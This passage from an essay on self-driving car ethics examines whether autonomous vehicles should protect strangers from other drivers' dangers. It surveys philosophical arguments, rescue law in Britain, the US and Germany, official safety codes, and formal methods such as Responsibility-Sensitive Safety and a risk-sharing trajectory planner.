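Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that a decision is in a person's interest if it improves their prospects when it is made, whatever happens later. A traveller who takes the plane because it is safer than the boat has chosen prudently even if the plane crashes. Modern glued-in windshields occasionally delay a rescue and cause a death, but they were still in the interest of the person who died. The argument holds only if the change does not raise the risk for any identifiable group.

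They did not apply this to protective manoeuvres, but it is easy to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protective policy raises a person's yearly chance of serious injury as an occupant by one in a million and lowers it as a pedestrian by five in a million. Somebody who both rides and walks then has a yearly chance of serious injury that is four in a million lower overall. Even if he later hurts his neck while his car shields a stranger, the policy had lowered his overall risk beforehand.

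The gain depends on other people's cars following the policy too. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, summarise an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that letting people choose their own cars' settings would lead to a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever settings others choose, each person is safer in a car that puts its occupants first. But if everyone chooses such a car, everyone is less safe than if all cars minimised total harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should make harm minimisation compulsory.

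Hübner and White compare this with an older argument by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose a rule will affect N people, and that you have an equal chance of turning out to be any of them. If U₁ is how well the first person would fare, U₂ the second, and so on, your expected outcome is:

(1/N × U₁) + (1/N × U₂) + … + (1/N × Uₙ)

This is simply the average outcome, so a self-interested person should choose the rule with the best average.

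But real road users do not have equal chances. In the invented example above, somebody who drives everywhere and never walks takes on the extra one-in-a-million risk and gets no benefit as a pedestrian. People like him are an identifiable group whose risk has gone up, which violates Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition. A defender could reply that other cars will sometimes shield him as well, or that self-driving cars as a whole make him safer than he was. Someone would have to collect figures to test the first reply. The second compares his risk with what it would be without self-driving cars, rather than with his risk if the cars had no protective policy.

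Even a policy that lowers everyone's risk can be wrong. Hübner and White cite John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill a person chosen at random whenever that person's organs would save two or more patients. Each of us would be more likely to receive an organ than to be killed for one, yet hardly anyone wants such a lottery.

### People who would otherwise be safe

Hübner and White think the lottery is wrong because it makes use of somebody who was in no danger. They want special protection for people who are "uninvolved" in a crash. A car should not drive into a pedestrian on the pavement or a roadside café to save people on the road, even if fewer would die. Among people already involved, they still want the car to minimise harm.

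They suggest two ways to tell who is uninvolved. The first draws on Foot and defines the uninvolved as people who would be unaffected if the car took no action. Their right not to be killed outranks other people's right to be saved. The second draws on an earlier paper by Thomson, in which a mayor has invited a man to picnic on a railway track and promised him that it is safe, while five workmen on another track have received warnings and higher wages. The picnicker has the stronger claim against the mayor. In traffic, the uninvolved would be people who may reasonably expect to be safe where they are and have not entered a risky situation. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) starts from the similar idea that people expect safety on the pavement but implicitly accept some risk when they step onto the street.

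Hübner and White leave open which reading is better, so two designers could both claim to follow them and build protective cars that behave in opposite ways. In the crosswalk case, the occupant of the stopped car is involved on both readings, since he is in traffic and the distracted driver will hit him unless the car moves. If his car were instead in the next lane, where it could block the driver, he would be involved only on the second reading, because he chose to travel by road. On the first, he would be uninvolved because he would be unharmed if the car did nothing, so the car must not put his life at risk.

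They raise an objection from Foot's work that a car about to crash may be in the position of her tram driver, who has only duties not to harm and should simply do the least injury. They answer by falling back on the second reading, which doesn't depend on the difference between doing and allowing harm. The objection has less force for protective interventions anyway, since the threat to the pedestrian comes from another vehicle.

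Another problem is that almost any manoeuvre slightly increases somebody's risk. If uninvolved people could veto even the smallest increase, a car could not edge sideways within its lane to shield a cyclist. Hübner and White write mainly about killing, so their rule needs a threshold before engineers can apply it to small risks, and "unreasonable risk" in the no-harm principle is the obvious candidate. They do claim that fixed limits have a practical advantage, because other drivers can more easily predict a car that never swerves into the next lane than one that calculates the best outcome each time.

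### When the danger may not be real

Self-driving cars may have a greater responsibility to help because they can do more than human drivers. Goodall notes that their software estimates risks continuously and that designers can decide in advance what it should do. Lin adds that programmers have months to think, so they lack the excuse of a driver who panics. In his version of the crosswalk case, a car dodges a pickup truck and leaves several children in the truck's path. Lin holds the car or its programmer responsible for killing them, and compares the car's move to pulling away a shield in front of gunfire. Woollard's account of doing harm suggests a milder judgment, because the car removes only itself from the truck's path. Either way, it is harder to excuse a designer who foresaw the situation and ignored it.

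However, being better able to help does not prove a duty to help. A strong swimmer has no duty to patrol the beach, though she has less excuse than other people if she ignores someone drowning in front of her. A car's predictions are also less certain than these stories suggest. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* emphasises that a car acts on overlapping probabilities. It may predict that a driver hasn't noticed a pedestrian when the driver is already braking.

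A simple sum shows when a protective intervention is worth the risk of a false alarm. Measure harm on a scale where one death counts as 1. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, b the harm that the intervention would prevent, c the harm it would add to others when the danger is real, and f the harm of a false alarm. The car should intervene only if:

q(b − c) > (1 − q)f

Rearranging this gives the condition that q must exceed f ÷ (b − c + f). With invented values of 0.35 for b, 0.02 for c and 0.005 for f, q must exceed 0.005 ÷ 0.335, or about 1.5 per cent. That sounds easy to achieve, since the car could be wrong 98 times out of 100 and still do more good than harm.

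But real dangers are rare. Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 is dangerous, and that the car's detector catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. In 100 million encounters, it catches 990 of the 1,000 real dangers. If it raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of the safe encounters, it also produces about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. That share is below the threshold, so the car should not act. The table compares this detector with two that raise fewer false alarms.

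| Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance an alarm is real | Net harm prevented | Harm from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 100,000 | 1.0% | 327 | 500 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 990 | 10,000 | 9.0% | 327 | 50 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 600 | 10,000 | 5.7% | 198 | 50 |

With the second detector, about 9 per cent of alarms are real and the car should act. The third misses four dangers in ten but is still better than the first because it raises far fewer false alarms. An engineer who wants a car to protect strangers should therefore work at least as hard on avoiding false alarms as on detecting the last few people in danger. Gentler interventions also help. If f were 0.001, perhaps because the car only waits a moment longer at a crossing, q would need to exceed only 0.3 per cent, and even the first detector would be good enough.

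The sum leaves out most of what this section has discussed, including rights and consent. It gives harm to a passenger who accepted the policy the same weight as harm to a person in a café who did not. It also treats harm the car causes as no worse than harm it fails to prevent. If harm the car causes should count ten times as much, c becomes 0.2 and f becomes 0.05, q must exceed 25 per cent, and none of the three detectors is good enough. People who agree on every fact about a detector can therefore still disagree about whether to switch it on. Designers would have to apply an absolute right for uninvolved people, or any absolute rule against causing harm, before doing the sum.

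### Exploitation and hidden self-protection

People may change their behaviour once they know what a car will do. Lin suggests, without giving data, that drivers might "game" a cautious car by cutting in front of it, knowing it will slow down or swerve. If a car shields strangers, pedestrians might cross more carelessly, and somebody could fake an emergency to hold the car in place. In the sum above, careless crossing would make alarms more likely to be real, so the policy would appear to prevent more harm, although some of those dangers would not have arisen without it.

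Cutting in works just as well against a car that only tries to avoid collisions, so it is not a particular objection to benevolence. Careless crossing is a more specific risk of protective cars, but it seems modest, because few people would risk their lives expecting a stranger's car to protect them. Designers could also keep protective actions brief and have the car record them, which would make faking an emergency less rewarding. If exploitation became common, that would be a reason to change the policy, but hardly to stop protecting pedestrians who really are in danger.

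Manufacturers have their own incentive to cheat. Goodall expects some owners to reject any avoidable risk to themselves, and a company could please them by making its software intervene less readily to help others. The company might not be able to advertise this, but the model could become known for it. The company could easily hide such a preference in the threshold for q. If it raised the threshold from 1.5 to 10 per cent, it could say that it was worried about false alarms, and with any of the three detectors the car would never intervene on an alarm alone. Goodall thinks that outsiders would struggle to prove intent, because the software is complex and the decisions of learned systems are hard to trace to their causes.

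The same secrecy could hide a breach of the narrower no-harm principle, such as a car regularly drifting towards smaller vehicles, so adopting that principle would not remove the problem. Goodall proposes testing, either by government or through industry self-regulation. Testers could do this without reading the code, by staging the same emergency many times, with and without a dummy in the passenger seat, and measuring how much risk the car takes in each case.

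Self-regulation would be fragile under Berkey's account of what companies owe one another's customers. Berkey thinks each firm is obligated not to be the first to sell cars that systematically put their occupants ahead of everyone else, but that if one firm does, the others are probably permitted to follow.

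## What law and official codes require

The race Berkey describes between firms would matter less if legislators set one rule for every car. Part of such a rule already exists, because traffic law and negligence law require drivers to take care not to injure people. Far fewer laws require anyone to help a stranger, and they vary considerably between countries.

### Rescue by strangers

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, a person generally has no legal duty to rescue a stranger. A passer-by who could pull Singer's drowning child from the pond may legally walk past, however badly we think of him. The duty of care requires people to act with reasonable care towards anyone their conduct may endanger, but it does not apply here because the passer-by's conduct endangered nobody.

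The rule that people need not rescue others has exceptions. A person who created the danger, even innocently, usually has to act. Parents must protect their children, and carriers such as bus companies must take reasonable care to protect their passengers. Someone who begins a rescue may not abandon it if that would leave the victim worse off. A few American states, including Vermont and Minnesota, also require easy rescues by statute, with small fines for those who refuse.

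The exception for carriers works against the pedestrian in Goodall's crosswalk case. If courts treat a robotaxi company as a carrier, it must take reasonable care to protect its passenger from the distracted driver, but it owes the pedestrian only careful driving. A cautious company lawyer would probably want the car to move out of the distracted driver's way.

The exception for abandoned rescues looks more promising, since the stopped car is already shielding the pedestrian. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Police officers attending an accident on an icy road put up a warning sign and took it away when they left, and two drivers later died in a collision there. The court held that the officers had not made the road more dangerous than if they had never come, so they owed the drivers no duty of care. By the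 same reasoning, a car that happens to shield a pedestrian and then leaves has only stopped helping, which is consistent with Woollard's account of allowing harm.

Many countries in continental Europe require people to help strangers. Under section 323c of the German Criminal Code, a person who fails to help in an accident or emergency can go to prison for up to a year. The duty applies only when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of that person, particularly if he can give it without putting himself in considerable danger or neglecting other important duties. France has a similar offence with a maximum sentence of five years. These laws require far less than Singer does. The German duty probably would not apply to an occupant facing a 30 mph collision, because of the danger to himself.

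Duty-to-rescue laws apply to people, not cars. An occupant who sees somebody lying injured at the roadside may have to call an ambulance, but an empty car that drives past commits no offence. An employee who saw the injured person through the car's cameras might have a duty to help under the German law, though its drafters had no reason to consider people watching from a control room.

### Stopping after a crash

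Drivers involved in a crash have a separate duty to help the injured, even if the crash was not their fault. In California they must stop, identify themselves and give injured people reasonable assistance, such as arranging transport to a hospital. German traffic regulations also require people involved in an accident to help the injured. Drivers in these places therefore have a limited duty to act, which may include helping somebody whose own mistake caused the crash.

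British law requires less of drivers after an accident. *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, explains that drivers must stop and give identifying details. If they do not, they must report the accident to the police in person within 24 hours. This duty does not include first aid.

The commissions asked who should carry out the duty when a car has no driver. If the car carries a "user-in-charge", their term for somebody qualified and fit to take over the driving, they saw strong reasons to give the duty to that person. But the car might be empty, or carry only small children or adults who have been drinking. The commissions suggested that other road users could copy details displayed on the stopped car and reach a person through a 24-hour telephone helpline.

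Accident reporting is hard to automate. European rules have required new car models since April 2018 to call the emergency services automatically after a serious accident, but the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission pointed out that this covers only major impacts, such as those that set off an airbag. A car's sensors might not register a minor impact, and the commissions gave the example of one that injures a small dog. A human driver who feels a bump can get out and look, but a driverless car that has not detected a collision will drive on. Whether it meets the duty to stop therefore depends partly on how well it can detect light contact.

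According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, a vehicle in Britain that drives itself for the whole journey will have an operator. This company will handle non-driving tasks, including responding to incidents such as breakdowns. According to the department's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), new regulations for driverless passenger services also let emergency responders receive a wider range of information, so that they know how to deal with a vehicle after an incident.

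A remote operator can call an ambulance and talk to an injured person but cannot give first aid, such as pressing on a wound. Only passengers and passers-by can do that, and in Britain they generally have no duty to. Florida exempts fully autonomous vehicles from the duty to give information and render aid, provided that the owner promptly reports the crash to the police or the vehicle can alert them itself. The exemption is reasonable for first aid but broader than it needs to be. A car can still light the scene and stay where it shields an injured person from traffic, and legislators could require both.

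### A car limited to the duty of care

The duties described so far mostly apply after somebody is hurt. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to turn existing law into instructions for software in the seconds before a crash. The paper, a collaboration between Ford and Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, treats driving as a social contract set out in traffic laws and court decisions. It concludes that a car's ethical obligations go no further than the duty of care it owes to other road users.

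One set of ranked rules requires a self-driving car first to maintain its duty of care to everyone, second to actively avoid harm, and third to follow the traffic code. When the rules conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority.

The cited legal sources mainly concern a driver's own collisions. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for American state laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with pedestrians. California's jury instructions require drivers to watch the road and control their speed, and mention swerving as well as braking if that would be a reasonable way to avoid a collision. None of these sources requires a driver to prevent a collision between two other people.

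The defence of necessity sometimes allows a person to break a rule to avoid a greater harm. Florida's jury instructions require a real and imminent danger that the defendant did not intentionally cause. The defendant must also have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. The danger may threaten the defendant or "a third person", so the defence could cover a driver who crosses a line on the road to protect a stranger. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to hospital, the judge remarked that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". But the defence does not oblige anyone to break a rule.

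D'Amato and colleagues translate all this into zones around the car. The "duty of care envelope" is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user, and it varies with speed, the road surface and whether the other party is a vehicle or a person on foot. Inside it is the "collision envelope", which is close to the car's surface, with some allowance for uncertainty. If the software predicts that somebody will enter the inner zone, a collision is imminent. The software then looks for a path in this order:

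1. A path that avoids the collision, keeps the proper distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. A path that avoids the collision and obeys the code, but comes too close to the person or object the car is about to hit.
3. A path that avoids the collision by breaking the code, provided that the car can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state.
4. If no such path exists, the hardest useful braking and steering to make the collision milder.

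At every step, the car must stay outside the duty of care envelope of everyone who is not already part of the emergency.

One example is a two-lane road with a double yellow line, which drivers may not cross to overtake. A pedestrian steps out in front of a self-driving car that cannot stop in time. If the other lane is empty, the car may cross the line. If an oncoming vehicle is too close, the car must stay in its lane and brake fully, although it will still hit the pedestrian. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes describes the same choice with a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane. He asks why it would be acceptable to swerve into another car "that was obeying the law".

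The principles therefore do not permit a car to endanger one person to protect another, if "endanger" means breaching the duty of care, but they do permit very small increases in risk. For example, a car that crosses the line when an oncoming vehicle is far away puts that vehicle's driver at slightly more risk but stays outside the envelope. This gives engineers the kind of threshold that Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people lacked. The size of the envelope matters because, as D'Amato and colleagues recognise, a very cautious one would rule out escapes that are safe for everybody.

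They also count any collision as harm, however minor. The car would therefore hit the pedestrian at speed even if swerving would only have scraped the side of an oncoming lorry. Gerdes defends this in the Stanford HAI interview by arguing that nobody can know how other road users will react or what a particular impact will do. That is a good reason not to compare two similar collisions, but it is less convincing when one involves a pedestrian and the other is a glancing blow between two vehicles.

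In Goodall's crosswalk case, the principles seem to require the car to leave. The distracted driver is about to enter its collision envelope, and the car can lawfully move into the next lane, so the software should make that move as long as the car keeps its distance from the pedestrian. The later collision between the driver and the pedestrian would not involve the car's envelopes. The no-harm principle allows the car to stay or leave, but a planner built around the car's own collisions chooses to leave, which is worse for the pedestrian.

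Engineers could add protection for strangers as a fourth rule, below the other three. The car would help only when it could do so lawfully, without breaching its duty to anyone or accepting an avoidable collision. It might sound its horn, but it would not stay in place at the crosswalk. D'Amato and colleagues would regard even this as more than the social contract requires, because in their view the law adequately defines a car's ethical responsibilities as well as its legal ones. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in a pond already believes the law leaves out some moral duties. D'Amato and colleagues' principles work better as a minimum that courts and engineers could both accept.

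In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) makes the stricter proposal that cars should brake by default in crash scenarios rather than take evasive action. He observes that philosophers have never found a widely accepted explanation of why it is permissible to redirect a threat but not to push someone into its path. One response is to rule out redirection too, as he notes Thomson herself eventually did. A car that brakes in its own lane is easier to predict, but on an empty road it might hit a pedestrian it could have steered around without endangering anyone. The default therefore needs an exception for when the car has a clear escape route.

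### Federal and Californian rules

In the United States, the states write the traffic codes, while the federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment. The federal safety statute defines motor vehicle safety in terms of protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and of death or injury in an accident. This definition is very close to the no-harm principle. A car that often failed to detect cyclists could count as defective under it, but it would be hard to call a car defective for not protecting a cyclist from somebody else's truck.

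Recent federal work has stayed within these limits. NHTSA issued an order in 2021 requiring companies to report certain crashes, and revised it in 2025. In September 2025 it announced plans to update equipment standards written for cars with human drivers, such as those for windscreen wipers. Neither measure addresses how a car should behave when it could help a stranger.

California's 2018 rules for the public use of driverless cars require manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to obey the traffic code, except when breaking it is necessary to enhance the safety of occupants "and/or other road users". The exception applies no matter who created the danger. A company could reasonably cite it if its car crossed a line on the road to shield a cyclist from another vehicle, but the rules do not require companies to design cars that would do this.

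Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has allowed police officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car without a human driver breaks a traffic rule. A company now has to consider that it might receive a notice if its car intervenes to protect someone, but will not if the car drives past. The 2018 exception should protect a company that can show its car had good reason to break the rule, so the company would need to keep the sensor data.

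### The German code and act

Germany dealt with these conflicts more directly. In 2017 an ethics commission of lawyers, philosophers and others, appointed by the transport minister, published rules for automated driving. Under these rules, automated systems should be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". Where this is possible, the commission thought that introducing the technology might be a social and ethical obligation. That is a benevolent reason for a state to allow self-driving cars, but it offers little guidance on how any one car should behave.

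Several of the rules concern individual emergencies. Protecting human life comes before protecting animals or property. In an unavoidable accident, software may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

The members could not agree on a consistent explanation for this last rule. They cited a Federal Constitutional Court judgment about hijacked planes, which held that the state may not treat innocent people merely as a means of saving others. But they also considered an argument much like Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's for programming cars to lower everyone's risk equally. The commission declined to conclude from this argument that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought that minimising the number of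 victims might be permissible when all the possible victims are already in imminent danger, although the experts disagreed.

The commission also rejected any duty of solidarity that would require people to sacrifice themselves for others. This rules out a car that drives its occupant off a cliff to save a school bus. It does not obviously rule out a car that holds its place at a crosswalk at the risk of giving its occupant a sore neck, because the commission was concerned with killing and serious injury. The German code therefore leaves some room for benevolence if designers can keep the danger to the occupant low.

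The German act of 2021 adopted only some of the commission's rules. It requires a self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If all the alternatives threaten human life, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The act omits the commission's bans on sacrificing uninvolved people and on offsetting victims against one another, but it doesn't require a car to save the greater number.

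A manufacturer should not take these omissions as permission to sacrifice people. Most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as forbidding anyone to offset one life against another, and the constitution ranks above the act. But the act itself contains no instruction for choosing between harming one person and harming five.

A decree of June 2022 added a rule about occupants, after a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would put them first. If a car can avoid a collision that endangers its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it must not prioritize its occupants' protection over theirs. This rule might apply to the crosswalk case if pulling away counts as endangering the pedestrian. However, a court that followed the reasoning in *Tindall* would probably say that it does not, and a 30 mph collision may not threaten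 the occupant's life. The decree does not require a car to rescue anyone.

### The European expert report

Under non-maleficence, Bonnefon and colleagues ask that self-driving cars pose no more risk of harm than manual driving, a standard similar to the German balance of risks. Their report for the European Commission adds the fairness condition that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or motorcyclists, should face greater risk than under conventional driving.

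In the invented figures from Awad and colleagues, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Under this condition, a program that killed 20 passengers and 21 cyclists would fail, even though it would cut total deaths by more than half. Awad's program B, which saves only one cyclist, would pass. The experts partly address this in a separate recommendation that cars may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same protection as others. They do not want vulnerable people to have to adapt to new dangers.

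The report treats beneficence mostly as a matter of mobility and sustainability, not of helping in other people's emergencies. For unavoidable crashes, it recommends no fixed ranking of victims. It would accept a car's behaviour if that behaviour follows from the way the car continually distributes risk, in pursuit of safer roads and more equal protection. Giving cyclists extra room fits this approach well. The report is only advice, so a company that ignores it breaks no law unless legislators adopt the same requirements.

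### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles and consider them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, sets out ten draft principles.

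The department decided that self-driving cars must at least match careful and competent drivers. It considers this a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. One of two alternatives the Law Commissions had earlier put forward was a car as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident. That would have been close to a pure no-harm standard, since a car could meet it while ignoring every danger that other people created. A careful and competent driver presumably does somewhat more, such as sounding the horn when a child runs towards a van. The Highway Code forbids stationary drivers to use the horn except when another road user poses a danger.

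Principle 3 of the draft states that vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards, and take appropriate action "to avoid or minimise harm". Under Principle 6, they should minimise risk to occupants and other road users without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, and minimise the potential for harm when risks do arise. Neither principle mentions who created the hazard. A company could read them as covering only dangers that involve its own car, while a campaigner for pedestrians could read them as requiring cars to intervene to protect people from other dangers. The reference to human drivers supports the company's reading, because British drivers have no general duty to rescue. The draft also does not explain whether a car may endanger one person to lower the total harm, which it would need to do on the broader reading.

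The draft is weaker on fairness than the European report. The hypothetical program that killed one extra cyclist while saving 60 passengers would fail the European test, but under the draft its makers could argue that the increase in risk for cyclists was not "disproportionate".

Some respondents wanted firmer wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne describe their law firm's proposal to require cars to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only "seek to" do so, as in the draft. The firm also found the request to "be considerate around" vulnerable people weaker than the general standard. An inspector could verify active steps more easily than intentions, but the change would not settle whether those steps must include protecting strangers from other drivers.

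According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation closed on 9 September 2026 and the Act should take full effect in the second half of 2027. The department still has to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final text. The trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports the careful and competent standard but asks for further guidance on how to apply the principles. If that guidance included even one sentence about dangers the car did not create, manufacturers would know which interpretation to design for.

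## How each principle works in software, simulation and robot experiments

Even if Britain's guidance settles which dangers a car must respond to, engineers will still have to turn its answer into something a computer can check many times a second. Researchers have tried this for both principles, using distance rules that stop a car from causing a crash, a path planner that distributes risk among the people nearby, a training reward that makes cars give way to one another, and a controller that makes small robots leave their route to rescue others. Goodall's crosswalk case can be used to check each design, because a stopped car has a reason to stay and shield the pedestrian only if its software takes into account a collision between two other parties.

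### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known mathematical version of the no-harm principle is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care. They start from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid ever being surrounded is to stay parked. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a crash and that it be able to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

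RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another car from behind, cut in recklessly, or force its way through just because it has priority. It must take care where it cannot see well, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

The first rule needs a definition of a safe following distance. RSS assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind speeds up during its response time and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe distance d is then:

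d = uρ + ½aρ² + (u + aρ)² ÷ (2b) − v² ÷ (2B)

Here u is the rear car's speed and v is the front car's speed. The rear car's response time is ρ, its maximum acceleration during that time is a, and its minimum braking afterwards is b. The front car's maximum braking is B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (B). It stops after 20² ÷ 16, or 25 metres. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during its 0.5-second response time, covering 10.25 metres and reaching 21 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² (b) and needs another 21² ÷ 8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The rear car travels 65.4 metres in total and the front car 25, so the gap between them must be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds' driving.

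Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this rule with a mathematical proof rather than on the road. When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is defined so that the rear car cannot hit the car in front during this response. The next stretch of driving therefore also starts from a safe gap, and the same argument repeats until the end of the trip. The researchers extended the proof to roads with several lanes and showed that nobody would collide if every driver responded in this way. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an academic introduction, explains that RSS is less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into checkable conditions.

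The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and in the worst case a gap of 40.4 metres is about 5 metres too short. Designers could assume that any car ahead might stop dead, but that would raise the safe distance to 65.4 metres, and normal traffic could not flow with gaps that long. Better brakes would help more, because a rear car that could reliably brake at 6 m/s² would need a gap of only 22 metres. These values determine what every driver may assume about the others, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose them, which would mean deciding how much risk is unreasonable.

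RSS also allows a car to drive assertively. A car that never affected other drivers could change lanes only into gaps large enough that nobody had to slow down, so it would hold up dense traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and adds that each society decides where assertive driving becomes aggressive.

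*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out that it is unrealistic to expect everybody to follow the rules all the time. The rules can still help to decide who is responsible for a crash, namely whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) likewise takes RSS to promise that a self-driving car will never cause an accident, which is much weaker than promising that it will avoid every accident.

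Engineers can add RSS to a car without rewriting its existing driving software. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which that software stays in control while the gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, a switch hands control to a second controller that only carries out the RSS response, and hands it back once the gap is comfortably safe again. This design suits a car that runs on a large learned model, because engineers can verify the second controller even if they cannot trace the model's decisions.

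### The duty to avoid other people's crashes

The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to do more than avoid causing crashes. Suppose a self-driving car is keeping to its lane when a car on its right drifts towards it. The other driver ought to stop drifting, but if he doesn't, the self-driving car must brake, move left or do both, as long as it still responds properly to everyone else and stays within set limits on braking and steering. This is a limited positive duty, because the car must protect a careless driver, as well as its own occupant, from a danger it did not create.

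In the formal version, however, the duty covers only crashes that would involve the car itself. At Goodall's crosswalk, the distracted driver has failed to brake and the next lane is free, so RSS requires the stopped car to move out of his way. This move could be said to cause another crash, which the wording of the fifth rule forbids, but it passes the mathematical check because that covers only how the car responds to each road user around it, and the car pulls away at a safe distance from the pedestrian. RSS therefore gives the same answer as D'Amato and colleagues' ranked rules.

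Limiting the duty in this way lets RSS work out the car's limits for each neighbour separately. If one neighbour allows the car to accelerate at 1 m/s² and another requires it to brake at 4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s² and satisfies both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would also require a front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. The front car might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the one ahead. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to analyse all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and a different kind of proof.

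A duty to protect third parties would create the same difficulty. A car with ten neighbours has to check ten possible collisions of its own, and protecting third parties would add the 45 possible collisions among the neighbours. It is therefore easier to prove that a car follows the less demanding no-harm principle, which may be part of that principle's appeal to engineers.

### A planner that shares out risk

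RSS treats a gap as safe or dangerous and does not compare a likely bruise with an unlikely death. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a planner that weighs the likelihood of harm against its severity and tries to distribute risk fairly. It generates many possible paths for the car, estimates the risk each poses to every road user, and sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable. The car follows the best one until the next time step, when the planner repeats the process.

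The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm that the collision would do. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a most likely path with a spread of uncertainty around it. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends largely on how much the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is:

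change in A's speed = mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B) × relative speed of A and B

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits the back of a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 4.7 m/s and the car's by about 0.3 m/s, so nearly all the harm falls on the cyclist. The planner also uses separate harm curves for people inside a vehicle and people without one around them, which the researchers fitted to American crash records. It doesn't account for age or sex.

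A setting called the maximum acceptable risk defines "unreasonable risk" in the no-harm principle. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit, the car stays behind. The car may take a path above the limit only when no path is within it, and it then considers only risk, not speed or comfort. Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify the limit because they think road users should agree on it.

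When acceptable paths are available, the planner scores each one by adding up penalties for risk, discomfort and delay. The risk penalty has four parts. The first is the average risk to everyone, which is a form of harm minimisation. The second rises with the differences between people's risks. The third depends on the worst harm anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is. The fourth is subtracted for road users who are responsible for the danger, so their own risk counts for less.

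The table uses invented injury figures for a car between a truck and a cyclist to show what the inequality term does. It assumes nobody is at fault and the worst possible harm is the same in all three positions, and it gives equal weight to the average and the inequality.

| Position in the lane | Average risk | Difference in risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the truck | 4.5 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Centre | 3 | 2 | 5 |
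| Close to the cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, the car drives in the centre, whereas harm minimisation alone would put it close to the cyclist. If designers gave inequality less than half the weight of the average, the car would move back towards the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues leave these weights open too and suggest that different countries or even individuals might want different ones.

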